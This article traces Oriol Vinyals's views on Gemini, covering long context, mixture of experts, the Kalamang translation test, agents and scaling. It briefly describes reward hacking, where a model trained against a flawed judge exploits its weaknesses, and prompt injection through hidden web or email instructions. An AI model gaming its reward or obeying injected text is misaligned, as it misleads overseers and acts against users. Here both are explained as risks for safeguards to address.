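# Oriol Vinyals on long context, AI agents and thinking models, from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.5

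## Who Oriol Vinyals is and what he thought models lacked before Gemini

Oriol Vinyals, born in Sabadell, Catalonia, in 1983, is a machine learning researcher. He was a technical lead of Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, from the start of the project in early 2023 until August 2026, when he left for a new company, Discovery Loop, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). During that time, he spoke publicly and at length about three changes to Gemini. Gemini 1.5 (2024) could take in whole books or hours of video at once. Google presented Gemini 2.0 (December 2024) as a model that could act as well as answer, and it trained Gemini 2.5 (2025) to reason before answering. All three changes relate to weaknesses in earlier models that Vinyals had described in 2022.

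### Weights and context

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are small units of text, image, audio or video. In English text, a token averages about three quarters of a word. The model's weights, often many billions of numbers, determine how likely each possible next token is. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for instance whether it answers a question or just continues the text. It often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After that, the weights normally don't change as people use the model.

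A model in use can also draw on the information in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The user's instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents must all fit within that limit.

Suppose a user writes that her name is Marta, that she lives in Sabadell, and asks which country that is in. The model can answer "Spain" from its weights, because its training data mentioned the town many times. Her name is only in the context. If she asks for it a few minutes later, the model can look back and find it. If she opens a new conversation, or goes on for so long that her first message no longer fits in the window, the name is gone, while the model can still place Sabadell in Spain. (Some products save notes about a user and paste them into later conversations. That refills the context and leaves the weights alone.)

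An agent, finally, is a model that takes actions, such as browsing or running code, over many steps towards a goal.

### From translation to Gemini

Vinyals studied mathematics and telecommunications engineering in Barcelona and took his doctorate at Berkeley in 2013. His old university, the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, later gave him an honorary degree, and his speech appears in its *Oriol Vinyals, doctor honoris causa* (2025). He said in the speech that as a boy he loved the big questions of physics but felt that each would take him ten years before he could even begin. A lecture on AI suggested to him that a faster machine could learn the subjects for him.

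He joined Google Brain, Google's deep learning group in California. There Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used one network to compress a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a second to write the translation from that list. In English-to-French translation, the system scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based system. The method required very few assumptions about what the sequences contained, and Vinyals went on to treat images, game moves and much else as sequences too. Its memory was limited, however, because every input had to fit into a list of the same size. The network handled long sentences well but would have struggled with a book.

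He also worked with Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on distillation, which transfers what a large model has learned into a smaller one. He described the work in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a conversation published by The Transcript Desk in May 2026. The team trained 50 image models on 300 million pictures, each expert in a different subject such as cars or wild animals, and then distilled them into a single model. The distilled model was much more accurate than any single model trained on the raw data alone. Google still uses distillation to transfer abilities from its large Pro models to the smaller Flash ones.

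Vinyals then moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, where he took up reinforcement learning. The field was new to him, he told the newspaper Ara in *Oriol Vinyals* (2025). He helped lead AlphaStar, which defeated professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* (2026) reports. AlphaStar learned in two stages, an approach he later held up as a model for Gemini. But it could only play StarCraft, and this narrowness came to bother him.

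Before 2023 Google had several teams building large language models. Vinyals led some of the general-purpose work at DeepMind, and Dean steered similar projects elsewhere in the company. Dean recalled in the conversation published by The Transcript Desk that he wrote a half-page memo calling it silly to split ideas and computing power this way. Google merged Brain and DeepMind, and the combined laboratory set out to build Gemini as one model for text, images, audio and video. Vinyals and Dean led the technical work, and Noam Shazeer, another longtime Google researcher, joined them as a lead in 2024.

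### The record of his views

Vinyals has given his opinions mostly in posts on X and in podcast interviews, some of them hosted by his employer. A Google DeepMind employee interviewed him in May 2026, just as Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash, and an earlier account of his views on agents, summarised by The Decoder, also comes from a company podcast. Other interviews had independent hosts, including the technology podcast No Priors and the newspaper Ara, but even there he was usually promoting a product he led. His praise of Gemini therefore deserves some skepticism, and his admissions of weakness probably deserve more weight than usual. The transcripts are also imperfect. The one from May 2026 attributes the same joke, about Gemini's name and having twins, to Vinyals in one place and to Shazeer in another.

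### What he found missing in 2022

The fullest account of his thinking before Gemini is a two-hour interview from July 2022, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Oriol Vinyals*, recorded four months before ChatGPT's release. He was then research director and deep learning lead at DeepMind. He had new DeepMind models to promote here too, but he spent much of the interview on what they could not do.

Fridman asked whether an AI system could ever replace him as an interviewer, and imagined one with memories, a backstory and a reputation to lose. Vinyals replied that current training methods could not produce this. He called the models "passive observers" of data that people had created. They learned offline, and their weights stopped changing after deployment. AlphaStar and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, likewise did not keep training while they played against people.

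A conversation could affect only the model's context, which Vinyals called its working memory. He compared the model to a computer with a full hard drive, internet access and very little working memory. At the time, this memory held about 2,000 words (a little under 3,000 tokens), and "beyond that," he said, "we start forgetting what we've seen." A system might remember its name for a while and then forget it. He thought the field lacked both the technology for a memory that accumulates over a lifetime and the benchmarks to measure one.

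Vinyals raised two shortages in the same answer, limited context windows and the lack of continual learning. He described both as a matter of "memory and experience" and did not rank them. A larger context window lets a model consult more material at once, but the model keeps none of it after the conversation ends. Continual learning means improving from experience after training has ended, so it requires changes that last, either in the weights or in a store outside them. A laboratory could therefore make great progress on the context window without making any on continual learning.

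Vinyals also thought it wasteful that laboratories trained a whole new model from random weights every few months, whereas evolution, as he pointed out, builds on what came before. Throwing the old weights away "feels very sad", he said. DeepMind's Flamingo, which could converse about pictures, was a partial exception. DeepMind froze the 70 billion weights of Chinchilla, an existing language model, and added about 10 billion more to handle images, so Flamingo kept Chinchilla's language ability. Even so, Vinyals did not know whether the next language model would use Chinchilla at all, and he called expanding a trained network into a larger one "extraordinarily hard".

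Gato, another DeepMind model of that year, shows what he then meant by an agent. It was a single network of about a billion weights, small for the time. Its team trained it from scratch on web text, images and recordings of DeepMind's specialised agents acting in games and other environments. The team turned this data into whole numbers. In Vinyals's rough illustration, the numbers up to 10,000 stand for pieces of words, the next 10,000 for small patches of an image, and higher numbers for actions, such as a joystick move in an Atari game or the force in a robot's joint. Gato learned to predict the next number in the sequence. If that number stood for an action in a game, the game could carry it out and send back a new screen, and Gato would predict again.

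Vinyals defined an agent as something that can take actions in an environment, receive a new observation and act again. He did not mention a goal, which most later definitions include. Gato did not need a goal of its own because it only imitated its teachers, and it generally performed worse than they did. Vinyals had written on Twitter that Gato was not the end but the beginning. He told Fridman that a larger network might start to connect text from the internet with its actions in a game, a benefit the team had not yet seen.

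Vinyals felt sure that imitation could bring AI to human level within his lifetime, but "going beyond will require reinforcement learning and other things." His favourite example of a machine surpassing people was Go, where the rules determine who has won. He was not sure that anyone could define a similarly clear reward for intelligence in general, so whether machines would go far beyond people in his lifetime was "not so clear" to him. He had similar doubts about search, in which a system generates many candidate answers and discards the bad ones. Search suits games with a clear score, and AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, had done well by combining large models with a massive amount of search. But for many other tasks, he could not see how a system would tell which candidates to discard. He was more confident that models would need to grow.

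Vinyals was most encouraged that models had begun to learn new tasks from their prompts. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a task from a few worked examples in its context, with no change to its weights. Vinyals likened this to nearest neighbour, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. A nearest-neighbour program stores labelled examples and gives each new item the label of the stored example it most resembles, so it can be taught by adding examples, without any training. He suggested that prompting works in much the same way, but with a far more sophisticated measure of resemblance. Flamingo could also learn this way from images. After seeing a few images of sums with their answers, it could add up the numbers in a new image.

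This led Vinyals to a forecast he called "a pretty drastic hope", that in five to ten years a person might teach a general model to play StarCraft by talking to it. The teacher would upload the game's Wikipedia page and point out good moves, and the model would play, ask how it had done and try again. Vinyals was willing to accept that it might never match AlphaStar, and said the next step after superhuman play in a few games might be 20 percent performance across "all tasks". He left open whether the teaching should change the model's weights. Researchers might train the model a little further, add some new weights or rely on the prompt alone, and he expected them to settle the question by experiment.

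The transformer, the network design behind Gato and nearly all large language models, looks back over its input by content and not just by distance, so a remark from ten pages ago can count as much as the last sentence. Vinyals thought this was the source of its power, but it helps only if those ten pages fit in the context window, and he put the prompts of 2022 at around 1,000 words. He considered this limit the transformer's main flaw. Fridman suggested organising the memory in layers, and Vinyals answered that many researchers had tried this and that the field kept coming back to the plain design. To teach a model StarCraft through a prompt, he would have to show it videos, give it whole articles and answer its questions as it played. He said the context required for that "goes well beyond the current capabilities."

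## Gemini 1.5 and the million-token context

Google announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024, nineteen months after Vinyals described the short context window as the transformer's main flaw. In his launch post he wrote that the first model in the series, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was available in a private preview with a window of 1 million tokens. In research, the team had tested Gemini 1.5 on up to 2 million tokens of audio, 2.8 million of video and 10 million of text. Vinyals compared these numbers with those of earlier language models. The mathematician Claude Shannon's models of English, from around 1950, worked with two tokens at a time. LSTMs, the networks that had once "mesmerized" Vinyals and that he used for translation in 2014, could handle about 200. It felt "almost impossible" to him to be talking about hundreds of thousands of tokens, let alone millions.

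A million tokens is enough for over 700,000 words, 30,000 lines of code, 11 hours of audio or an hour of video, according to *Our next-generation model*, the launch announcement by Pichai and Hassabis, the heads of Google and Google DeepMind. The system samples one frame of video per second and turns each frame into about 258 tokens, so an hour of film without sound takes roughly 929,000 tokens. On the day of the launch, Konzelmann and Gworek (2024) told developers in *Gemini 1.5* that Gemini 1.0 could handle up to 32,000 tokens and that the largest context window of any publicly available model was 200,000.

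### Mixture of experts

The other novelty was the network design. At a press briefing for the launch, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Google announces Gemini 1.5 for developers to experiment on* (2024), Vinyals said that 1.5 Pro was as capable as 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model until then, and needed less computing power. He gave much of the credit to a design called mixture of experts. He explained that larger models are more capable but expensive to train and run. A mixture of experts has many parameters (weights), "but only a few of them activate" for a given query. He thought this was a little like the brain.

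A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention passes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network and uses all of its weights. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small network called the router. The router scores every expert for each token, and only the few experts with the highest scores process that token. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and passes the result to the next layer.

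A hypothetical model with 64 experts of 1 billion weights each, in which every token uses two experts, stores 64 billion weights but computes with only 2 billion for any one token. Leaving attention aside, it takes about as much computation per token as a model one thirty-second of its size. It still needs memory for all 64 billion weights, because the next token may use different experts.

Vinyals spoke of weights activating according to the kind of query, and Konzelmann and Gworek wrote that the model routes "your request" to a group of experts. Both descriptions are simplified, because the router usually chooses experts separately for each token, so a single sentence may pass through dozens of them. The division of labour among the experts develops during training rather than being assigned, and it often makes little sense to a person. By contrast, the 50 image models that Vinyals once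 helped distil each had a field of its own, such as cars. Noam Shazeer, later Vinyals's co-lead, helped invent the mixture-of-experts technique, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*.

### The cost of attention

Mixture of experts reduces computation in the part of each layer that handles tokens one at a time. It does not solve the problem of long context, because that problem lies in attention, which compares tokens with one another.

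Going from 32,000 tokens to 1 million makes the input about 31 times longer, but the number of comparisons grows much faster. In a language model, standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so 32,000 tokens give about 512 million pairs and 1 million tokens give about 500 billion, roughly 977 times as many. Going to 10 million tokens multiplies the number of pairs by another 100. The model must also keep some numbers in fast memory for every token it has read. The memory needed grows only in proportion to the input, but it also becomes very large with millions of tokens.

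Vinyals's colleagues described the effort in *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), an article on Google's company blog. The original plan was 128,000 tokens. Nikolay Savinov, one of the research leads, proposed a million because he thought an ambitious target would be good, and the team reached 512,000 first and then a million. Savinov said that 10 million tokens was already near the "thermal limit" of Google's TPUs, its own AI chips. One early user praised the preview's recall and wrote that the only things missing were speed and a lower price. Vinyals replied, "Latency is coming (down)". More than a year later, Google DeepMind still charged more for long prompts, listing Gemini 2.5 Pro at $1.25 per million input tokens and at $2.50 per million for prompts of more than 200,000 tokens.

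Google did not explain how the team made the jump. One engineer told Gartenberg of "one breakthrough that led to another and another" but did not name any of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the updated technical report of May 2024 in *The Gemini 1.5 Report*. He found little in the architecture section beyond praise for 1.5 Pro and a description of it as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. Google disclosed that pre-training used a wide variety of data and several groups of 4,096 TPUs. It did not disclose the number of weights or experts, or whether the model used standard attention. The factor of 977 therefore shows the size of the problem Google faced, but the actual increase in computation may have been very different. The one clue Mowshowitz noticed was that Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much smaller model distilled from Pro, did about as well as Pro on long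 inputs, so whatever made them possible did not depend on size.

### What Vinyals wanted it for

Machel Reid, another researcher on the project, told Gartenberg that his first reaction to a million tokens had been to ask, "What do you even use this for?" At the press briefing, Vinyals said the model showed great promise for in-context learning, which means learning a new task from the prompt.

This was close to the "drastic hope" of his 2022 interview, that a person might one day teach a model StarCraft by talking to it. The preview's window was more than 300 times as long as the ones he had complained about then, enough for an hour of recorded matches or a shelf of strategy guides. Window size was no longer the obstacle, but it was still unclear whether a model could learn from so much material.

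Vinyals discussed long context again that summer in the No Priors podcast episode *Google DeepMind's Vision for AI, Search and Gemini with Oriol Vinyals* (2024). The episode notes list the advances and challenges of long context among his topics, and a segment of about six minutes is titled "Infinite Context Length and Its Applications".

In 2022 Vinyals had treated the short context window and the lack of continual learning as separate limitations. With an unlimited window, the lack of continual learning would matter less, because a model could keep everything it had read or heard in context while its weights stayed fixed. *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, from the research group Epoch AI, makes this argument for a window of 10 billion tokens. Epoch considers the inability to learn after deployment one of the biggest limits on the usefulness of current systems,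 and thinks very long contexts are one way to address it. Such windows are a long way off with standard attention, which compares pairs of tokens, because 10 billion tokens would require 100 million times as many comparisons as 1 million. Shorter windows already give agents a working memory for long tasks.

### Finding a needle

The simplest check on a long window is the needle-in-a-haystack test. A researcher inserts a fact at a chosen point in a long text and asks the model for it, then repeats this with other positions and lengths. At launch, Pichai and Hassabis reported that 1.5 Pro found the needle 99 percent of the time in inputs of up to a million tokens. The updated report put recall at 99.7 percent for 1 million tokens and 99.2 percent for 10 million. The team also hid needles in video, as a line of text in a single frame, and in audio, as a spoken keyword. 1.5 Pro found the keyword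 every time in recordings of up to 107 hours.

These strong results rule out the possibility that the model ignored most of its input. The team also found that 1.5 Pro got steadily better at predicting the rest of a long work as it saw more of the preceding text, up to 10 million tokens. But a needle test is undemanding, because the model is told what to look for and only one passage fits. Mowshowitz called the test "highly saturated", meaning that models already scored so well on it that it was of little use for comparing them.

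Early users tried harder tasks, with mixed results. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, uploaded *The Great Gatsby* with two anachronisms inserted. Gemini 1.5 found both without being told what they were. It also flagged the "Swastika Holding Company", which sounds like an anachronism but is in Fitzgerald's original. Another user had it summarise a long video, which took only a minute, but the summary got the ending wrong.

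### Learning Kalamang from a book

At the briefing, Vinyals illustrated in-context learning with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. It has almost no presence online, so the model could have learned very little of it in training. The Gemini team put linguist Eline Visser's 573-page Kalamang grammar, a word list and some translated sentences into 1.5 Pro's context and asked it to translate new sentences.

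Without the materials, the model's translations were almost random. With them, it scored 58.3 when translating English into Kalamang on chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a reference version. Jeff Dean reported at launch that the best earlier model had scored 45.8 and that a person who had learned from the same materials had scored 57.0. Google therefore announced that the model had learned to translate about as well as a person would from the same content.

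In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam (2024) doubted that the book's grammatical explanations contributed much to the result. The book also contains example sentences with English translations, and the original experiment did not separate the two. The researchers gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash separately. They scored the output with chrF++, a stricter variant of chrF that takes word order into account, so their scores are not comparable with Google's 58.3.

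| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only the examples most similar to each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The example sentences make up less than a fifth of the book, but for translation into English they worked as well on their own as the whole book did. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since the full text contains more of the words in the test, and they found no statistically significant benefit from the explanations themselves.

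The last row of the table weakens the case for long context the most. For each word in the sentence to be translated, a simple program looked up five examples with similar strings of letters. The resulting prompts averaged about 800 words, short enough for the context windows of 2022, and they produced better translations into Kalamang than the entire book did. Vinyals's old comparison of prompting to nearest neighbour fits this experiment well, perhaps better than Google's description of learning from a grammar manual.

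Changing a model's weights also worked. The researchers trained a small translation model with 1.3 billion weights on the book's examples, which took an hour on a single graphics chip. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost as well as Gemini did with the full book, but clearly worse into English, at 28.6. Google's approach was more convenient because it needed no training, but for this task training the small model was cheaper.

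Aycock and colleagues used Flash because Pro was too expensive, and the larger model might make better use of the explanations. Google's results don't support this, though. Mowshowitz noticed in the technical report that the second half of the grammar book had given essentially no help. Aycock and colleagues also object to the comparison with a person, because the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction and the person may have kept learning from them during the test. In Google's evaluation, the same person, who was not fluent in Kalamang, rated both the model's translations and their own.

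This doesn't mean that models can't learn from books. When the researchers gave Gemini the examples along with a long, standardised description of grammatical features of Kalamang and English, such as word order, it got slightly better at telling genuine Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. Gemini could use grammatical information when it was in a suitable form and the task required it.

### Harder tests of long context

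A million-token window limits how much input a model can receive, but how well the model uses that input can vary a great deal below the limit. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks such as copying a string of repeated words. Chroma sells a database for retrieving passages, so it benefits if customers distrust long prompts, but its results agree with the figures the AI companies publish about their own models.

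Some failures have more to do with the type of question than with length. In the AbsenceBench test, a model receives a text and a copy with parts removed, and must identify what is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in the results that Willison, a programmer, reproduced in a piece also titled *AbsenceBench*. It scored 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems but only 30.9 on changes to computer code. Part of the reason may be that attention works by comparing tokens that are present, and a deleted line leaves nothing to compare.

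A test called MRCR provides the best record of performance over time on inputs of up to a million tokens. The model reads a very long conversation in which the user has made several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal. It must then reproduce one of the poems, such as the third. All eight match the description, so the model has to tell them apart and keep track of their order. This is harder than finding a single needle, but it still doesn't require drawing a conclusion from everything in the input.

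On the version with eight needles, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.0 percent for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 16.4 percent at 1 million. The smaller 2.5 Flash did better at 1 million, scoring 21.0 percent when allowed to reason before answering and 16.8 percent without. According to Google DeepMind's notes, the 128,000-token score is cumulative, so it includes shorter and easier inputs, while the 1 million score covers only that length. The drop would probably be less steep if both scores measured a single length. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro came out a year after Google first offered a million tokens, and it still performed poorly at that length on this test.

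Google DeepMind's model cards for *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July) show that scores rose quickly in 2026.

| Model | Average up to 128,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 54.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8% | 54.0% |

For most of this period, scores improved more at shorter lengths. Between 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, the score at 128,000 tokens rose by 23 points, while the score at a million tokens rose by less than 6. Then 3.6 Flash doubled the million-token score within about two months.

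By then, other laboratories had overtaken Google on the capability it had introduced. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog comparison from March, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 76 percent at a million tokens, against 24.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to CodingFleet's *Context window lie* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent on inputs between about half a million and a million tokens, and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 74.0 percent. But CodingFleet puts Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2 percent, less than half the score of Opus 4.6.

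Comparisons between companies are less certain than those between Google's own models. When Stanford CRFM researchers set up independent tests for *HELM Long Context* (2025), they found that companies had used different versions of both MRCR and the needle test. For Gemini 2.0, Google reported results on an internal version of MRCR that outside researchers could not run.

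## Gemini 2.0 and the move from chatbots to agents

Ten months after announcing Gemini 1.5, Google released the first Gemini 2.0 model and declared a new "agentic era", its slogan for the launch. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Pichai described agentic models as ones that understand more about the world around the user, think several steps ahead and take action on the user's behalf, "with your supervision". Vinyals's 2022 definition was looser and did not mention supervision.

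In December 2024, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google said it was twice as fast as 1.5 Pro and did better on important benchmarks. It could also use tools, such as Google Search and a program for running code. To use a tool, a model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. Paying subscribers also got Deep Research, which researched a topic and wrote a report on it.

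Most of the agents Google showed were prototypes. Project Astra was a conversational assistant for phones that could remember up to ten minutes of a session. Jules worked on programming problems under a developer's direction. Other agents followed the action on a player's screen in games such as *Clash of Clans* and suggested what to do next.

Project Mariner, another prototype, worked in the Chrome browser through an extension. The model received the pixels on the screen along with the page's text, code, images and forms, and chose where to type, scroll or click. The extension carried out each action, and the model then received the updated page. Google reported that Mariner scored 83.5 percent on WebVoyager, a test of tasks on real websites, and called the result state of the art. It also admitted that Mariner was slow and not always accurate.

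### From imitation to reward

Vinyals explained what he expected of agents in a 49-minute conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry. Google DeepMind released it on 12 December 2024, the week of the launch, as *Gemini 2.0 and the evolution of agentic AI with Oriol Vinyals* (2024). Wallstreetcn's *Google Gemini head explains* (2024) contains a lightly edited transcript.

Vinyals began by telling Fry that the training recipe had changed little: AlphaGo, AlphaStar and current language models all go through the same two stages. The first is imitation, which for a language model means pre-training. The network learns to reproduce what people have done, such as moves in recorded games or text from the internet. Fry suggested picturing the weights as the widths of pipes carrying water, and Vinyals agreed. After this stage, a StarCraft network makes plausible clicks and a language model writes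 plausible sentences, but neither has learned which of these lead to a good result.

Reinforcement learning, the second stage, adds a score. A won game earns 1 and a lost game 0. A good poem might likewise earn 1 and a mediocre one 0. The aim at this point, Vinyals said, is to surpass people and no longer to copy them. (AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, skipped imitation altogether and learned only by playing against itself.)

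For language models, he said, the second stage was often fairly short because their rewards were not clean. A chess program can verify a checkmate, but people disagree about which of two poems is better. Possible workarounds are to train another model on people's preferences and use it to score the output, or to have the model criticise its own output. Vinyals guessed that this kind of judging might work reasonably well 80 percent of the time.

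An accuracy of 80 percent is enough to be useful, but he warned that a model trained against an imperfect judge will exploit the judge's weaknesses. Suppose the judge always awards a win for a pawn on some odd square where no person would put it. The algorithm may discover this and play for that square every time. The 80 percent figure describes the judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs, but training steers the model towards the outputs that the judge gets wrong.

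Fry asked whether another model could act as the final judge. Vinyals answered that someone would have to train that model too, with the same shortage of reliable judgments. Experts could provide them, but not fast enough for training. If the algorithm updates the weights in three seconds, people can't review 10,000 outputs in that time.

Agents face both kinds of task. A program can easily check whether an agent booked a hotel room for the right dates, but whether the agent chose the best hotel is closer to the question about the poems.

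### The CPU and the digital body

The Decoder's *DeepMind Vice President sees AI on the brink of a fundamental shift* reports that in the interview Vinyals compared a finished model, with its weights frozen, to a "CPU". A CPU does a computer's calculating but needs other parts to be of much use. Vinyals wanted to give the model a "digital body" so that it could do things online or with a user's files as well as produce text. He listed a search engine, the ability to run code the model had written, and a browser as parts of this body.

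He used StarCraft as his example again, this time imagining a model that would learn the game without a human teacher. It would watch videos, read forums, download the game, play, find its own weaknesses and practise. A few weeks later it might email him to say it was ready for a match, which he thought was not too far-fetched. He added that most questions don't need such effort, and that someone who likes rice and wants an idea for dinner would not wait three weeks for an answer.

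Vinyals's boldest claim in the interview was that "anything a human can do on a browser" these systems could do "in principle", though he said there were still "a lot of steps". The argument is that an agent like Mariner can use a website as a person does, by seeing pixels and responding with clicks and keystrokes, so it doesn't need a special connection to each site. An agent with the same controls as a person may still use them incorrectly, but Vinyals expected this to happen less often as models got better at thinking and at understanding what users want.

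He said developers must be careful to sandbox these tools, isolating the environment in which a model acts so that the model cannot do anything unintended. He thought safety would become a greater concern as models went beyond what they had learned in training.

A sandbox works well for code because a mistake there can damage only the sandbox. An agent that buys plane tickets has to act outside it, so Google needed other safeguards for Mariner. According to Pichai's announcement, Mariner could act only in the browser's active tab and asked the user to confirm sensitive steps such as a purchase. Google was also training it to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

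### Planning and memory

Fry asked whether a model could also plan, for example by looking through her calendar, working out her payday and telling her to put off booking a holiday until the January sales. Vinyals thought models could do this kind of planning, but said it could become very complex because the model has to combine personal information from several sources.

Vinyals described how a model might use extra time on a request for yesterday's news. It could retrieve articles from about a hundred outlets, summarise each one for itself, group the summaries by topic and check any suspicious stories before writing a short summary for the user. The model would work out these steps itself, without anyone programming them. Vinyals did not know whether this was the best approach. Google would soon train models specifically to think before answering.

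All of this requires memory, and according to Wallstreetcn's transcript, Vinyals distinguished three kinds. Pre-training stores knowledge of the internet in the model's weights. Search lets a model retrieve specific things from the past. He saw this as an advantage over people, since he remembered only fragments of his first day at Google, while a search engine can bring back an old article with its pictures. The third kind is working memory, where the model keeps its drafts and intermediate summaries. He called the ability to handle millions of tokens in context a breakthrough of that year.

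Agents need a long context because each step they take adds to it. Suppose an agent is comparing hotels, and each step adds 5,000 tokens for the contents of a web page, the model's notes and its chosen action. A 32,000-token window, the size Gemini 1.0 had, would be full after about 6 steps, while a 1-million-token window would last for 200.

Software can work around a short context window by deleting old pages or replacing them with summaries. Vinyals thought some compression might be a good idea even with a long window, because too much information can overwhelm a neural network. But a summary may drop a detail, such as a cancellation fee, that matters forty steps later. A long window keeps the detail, but the model still has to find it among many similar pages. The MRCR test measures a similar skill, and even the later Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on it at a million tokens.

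### Diminishing returns

Fry also asked whether the gains from making models larger had levelled off. Vinyals said that performance kept improving with size, but that people should not expect as much progress in the next three years as in the last three. Each equal improvement required about ten times as many parameters. He compared this to tidying a room, where the first ten minutes make "a massive difference" but another ten minutes after seven hours make none.

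A simple formula, again only an illustration, shows how steep the cost can be. Some of a model's prediction error is irreducible, because no one could always guess the next word of a text. Training can shrink the rest. Suppose this reducible error E falls as C, the amount of computation used in training, to the power of minus 0.05, with k a constant:

E = k × C^(−0.05)

To halve the error, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. Ten times as much computation removes only 11 percent of the error, and the next factor of ten removes 11 percent of what is left. The same formula fits the tidying comparison quite well. Going from ten minutes to twenty doubles the effort and removes 3.4 percent of the mess. After seven hours, another ten minutes adds 2.4 percent to the effort and removes about 0.1 percent of the mess.

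A small drop in prediction error can still make a noticeable difference to what a model can do, and Vinyals said that better hardware alone would keep the trend looking good even if the architecture stayed the same for a year. But very large models have to run across many chips, and the time the chips take to communicate eventually makes further growth inefficient. He thought more of the improvement would have to come from better methods, including changes to the architecture, to the filtering of training data and to the order in which the model sees that data. Because a large training run is so expensive, his team saved up such innovations until it had enough to justify the next run. Giving a model more time to work on an answer was another way to scale, and he hoped it would get around some of the limits of pre-training.

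Data was the other constraint, because larger models need more of it and the internet is finite. Vinyals said researchers were exploring synthetic data, for example by rewriting existing knowledge in different words or in other languages. Fry wondered whether a model trained on its own version of the internet would get worse. Vinyals agreed that this seemed like a bad idea, because rewriting a text adds no new information. But he said current algorithms don't extract everything the original contains, so a model might still learn something from a rewritten version.

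He also saw unused material in video. Google nearly always trained on images and video together with text describing them. Vinyals wanted to know whether a model could work out the laws of physics from video without words, as children seem to learn partly by watching. He said in the remarks quoted by The Decoder that "we haven't quite seen a moment" when this happened. In May 2026 he was still discussing what a "GPT moment" for video would look like, according to the summary of Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*.

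### How close he thought AGI was

Despite these doubts about scale, Vinyals was not pessimistic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He said that if someone had shown him the models of 2024 five or ten years earlier and told him they came from a secret laboratory, he would have concluded that AGI had already arrived there or was very near. He thought the flaws people notice in daily use, such as made-up facts, were important. But "zooming out", he said, "it's getting pretty close."

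He gave no date in that remark and no test for when AGI had arrived, so the remark is hard to judge right or wrong. It fits with his warning about the next three years if agents, thinking and better data could make up for the shrinking gains from size.

He was more specific about superintelligence, meaning performance well beyond people's. He expected it first in scientific fields with clear criteria for success, and thought general models might need some specialisation to reach it. His example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he called "narrow but superintelligent". Scientists can compare its predictions with shapes measured in a laboratory, which gives the kind of reliable score he had told Fry was missing for poems.

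### Browser agents since 2024

Browser agents became an ordinary product within about a year. On 28 January 2026 Google launched auto browse, an agent in Chrome that opens websites and clicks on a user's behalf. A product director said in Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) that testers had used it to schedule appointments and fill out long forms. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) reports that Google closed Project Mariner in May and began moving many of its features into other products.

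Agents can now attempt much of what people do in a browser, as Vinyals predicted, and they succeed at most of the shorter tasks. OSWorld tests them on a whole desktop computer, which goes beyond his claim about browsers. Dong (2026) reports in *OSWorld-Pro* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4 percent on it. OSWorld checks only the final result, so Dong built a version that divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals to show where agents go wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent on this version. Across various models, Dong found mistakes that included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current goal.

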